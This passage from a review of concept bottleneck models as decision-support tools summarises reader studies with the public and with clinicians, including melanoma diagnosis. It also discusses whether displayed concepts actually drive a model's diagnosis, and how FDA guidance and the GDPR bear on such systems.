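If a study has no group that sees the model's answer without the concepts, any improvement among readers who see both may come entirely from the answer. The study must also include cases the model gets wrong, since one purpose of showing concepts is to help people notice its mistakes.

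Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran this design with 705 members of the public on two non-clinical tasks. With the help of the model's concepts, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent (concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request") and 342 told two species of sparrow apart (concepts included "striped chest"). Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the model got eight of the ten right. The model used six concepts in each task, and users could switch each one on or off.

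| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three forms of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support and the label alone was not, but neither version with concepts was significantly better than the label. The overall results therefore show that a concept model can help people, but they do not establish that showing its concepts helps more than showing the label alone.

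Seeing or editing concepts may have helped in some situations. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label. On birds, people who could edit concepts were right 88% of the time when they did and 79% when they didn't. On emails, they were about as accurate when they edited concepts (82%) as when they didn't (83%).

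About a third of the people who could edit never did. Leaving them out raised that group's accuracy on birds to 86%, just significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the original, because people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference on emails. That is evidence against carefulness as the whole explanation, but carefulness may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

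Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively edit them. The first two conditions are hard to separate, since the bird task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Many medical concepts may be more like the email concepts, because specialists often disagree about them.

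In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group with no support, so the people who remained in that group may have differed from those in the other groups. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400, but an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same results.

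Wrong concepts can do harm even when the model's answer is right. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, Bogani and colleagues looked at cases that the model had classified correctly. For people who could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional concept error reduced their odds of answering correctly by about 28%, while errors had almost no effect on people who could edit them. A hospital that judges a model only by its diagnoses would miss this harm, which occurs when a doctor sees an obviously false finding and rejects a correct diagnosis.

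### Reader studies with clinicians

Studies with clinicians are closer to medical practice but have covered only parts of the four-group design. The table shows how accurate the clinicians' own diagnoses were.

| Study | Clinicians | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | – |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | – |
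| Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* | 12 | – | – | – | 78.3% |

In the 2024 study, the model's diagnosis clearly helped clinicians, but adding concepts and marking where they appeared in the image made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The clinicians nevertheless became about 12% more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the model about 18% more. They also agreed with it slightly more often. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This rise could be due to chance, but concepts are supposed to reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses.

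The 2025 study did find a significant improvement of 2.8 percentage points. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so this is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result, including a more accurate model and a simpler display that showed only the model's most confident explanation.

The order of the tests may also explain part of the gain. Every dermatologist first diagnosed the images with only the model's answer, then did so again at least two weeks later with concepts added, so practice or memory could have helped. Chanda and colleagues consider memory unlikely, citing studies in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Giving half the dermatologists the concepts first would have shown whether the order mattered. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site,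 the improvement was similar in size (2.3 points) but not significant. Half of the lesions in the study were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are harmless.

Furby and colleagues let 12 doctors with dermatological expertise edit the concepts while diagnosing ten skin images. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a substantial benefit. It also had no comparison group that diagnosed without seeing concepts.

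It does show how clinicians use the controls. Seven of the 12 made 93 changes, of which 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes tended to bring the concepts closer to the reference labels but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. In simulations, researchers enter the true value of every concept they correct, whereas these clinicians changed only two or three concepts per image and often moved a slider to see what would happen.

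Furby and colleagues also found that when doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When doctors edited the concepts, they had agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time. The researchers suggest that editing keeps trust in line with the model's accuracy. But the doctors chose which images to edit, and may have picked those where they already doubted the model.

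In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Showing them concepts improved their play compared with showing the advice alone, but letting them edit the concepts did not improve it significantly further.

Evidence of this kind is scarce for explanations in general. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found no study that had comprehensively tested its explanations with clinicians. Two of the reviewed studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

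### Why approval does not show that a model used its explanation

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians' reported trust rose far more than their accuracy. A clinician who approves an explanation has judged that it fits the image and the diagnosis, but the explanation would look just as convincing if the model had reached its diagnosis in some other way.

The 2024 melanoma model diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two features of melanoma, so the features determined the diagnosis. For the 2025 version, the researchers added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, which let them train on images without feature labels. Dermatologists saw a diagnosis with supporting features in both cases, and they could not have known from the screen that the features no longer determined the diagnosis in the 2025 version.

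MedCBR has the same structure, but its explanations are even less connected to the decision. The image network predicts the diagnosis and the concepts side by side, so changing a concept cannot change the diagnosis. The language model is then instructed to assume that the diagnosis is correct and explain what the concepts imply. Even a good explanation therefore only justifies a diagnosis that the image network has already made. Harmanani and colleagues also tested a version in which the diagnosis did depend on the concepts. Its AUC on ultrasound was 92.0%, compared with 94.2% for MedCBR, so removing that dependence improved accuracy but meant that the concepts no longer explained the diagnosis.

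Only a test of the model, such as an intervention, can establish this link. Harmanani and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust written explanations too much, even when the prediction is wrong.

### What regulators expect

Official expectations of developers depend partly on whether the concept is a number. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on quantitative imaging seems to apply to an end-diastolic volume shown to a cardiologist, even if the model computes it only as a step towards the ejection fraction. The guidance would not apply to a yes-or-no finding such as "irregular margin".

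Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These provisions are narrower than the requirement Chanda and colleagues described in 2024, that all algorithm-based decisions be interpretable by the end user. In a clinic, the person concerned is the patient, not the dermatologist, and a diagnosis that a dermatologist makes with a model's help is not usually a solely automated decision. Neither the regulation nor the FDA's imaging guidance specifies how accurately a model must detect a yes-or-no finding that it displays.
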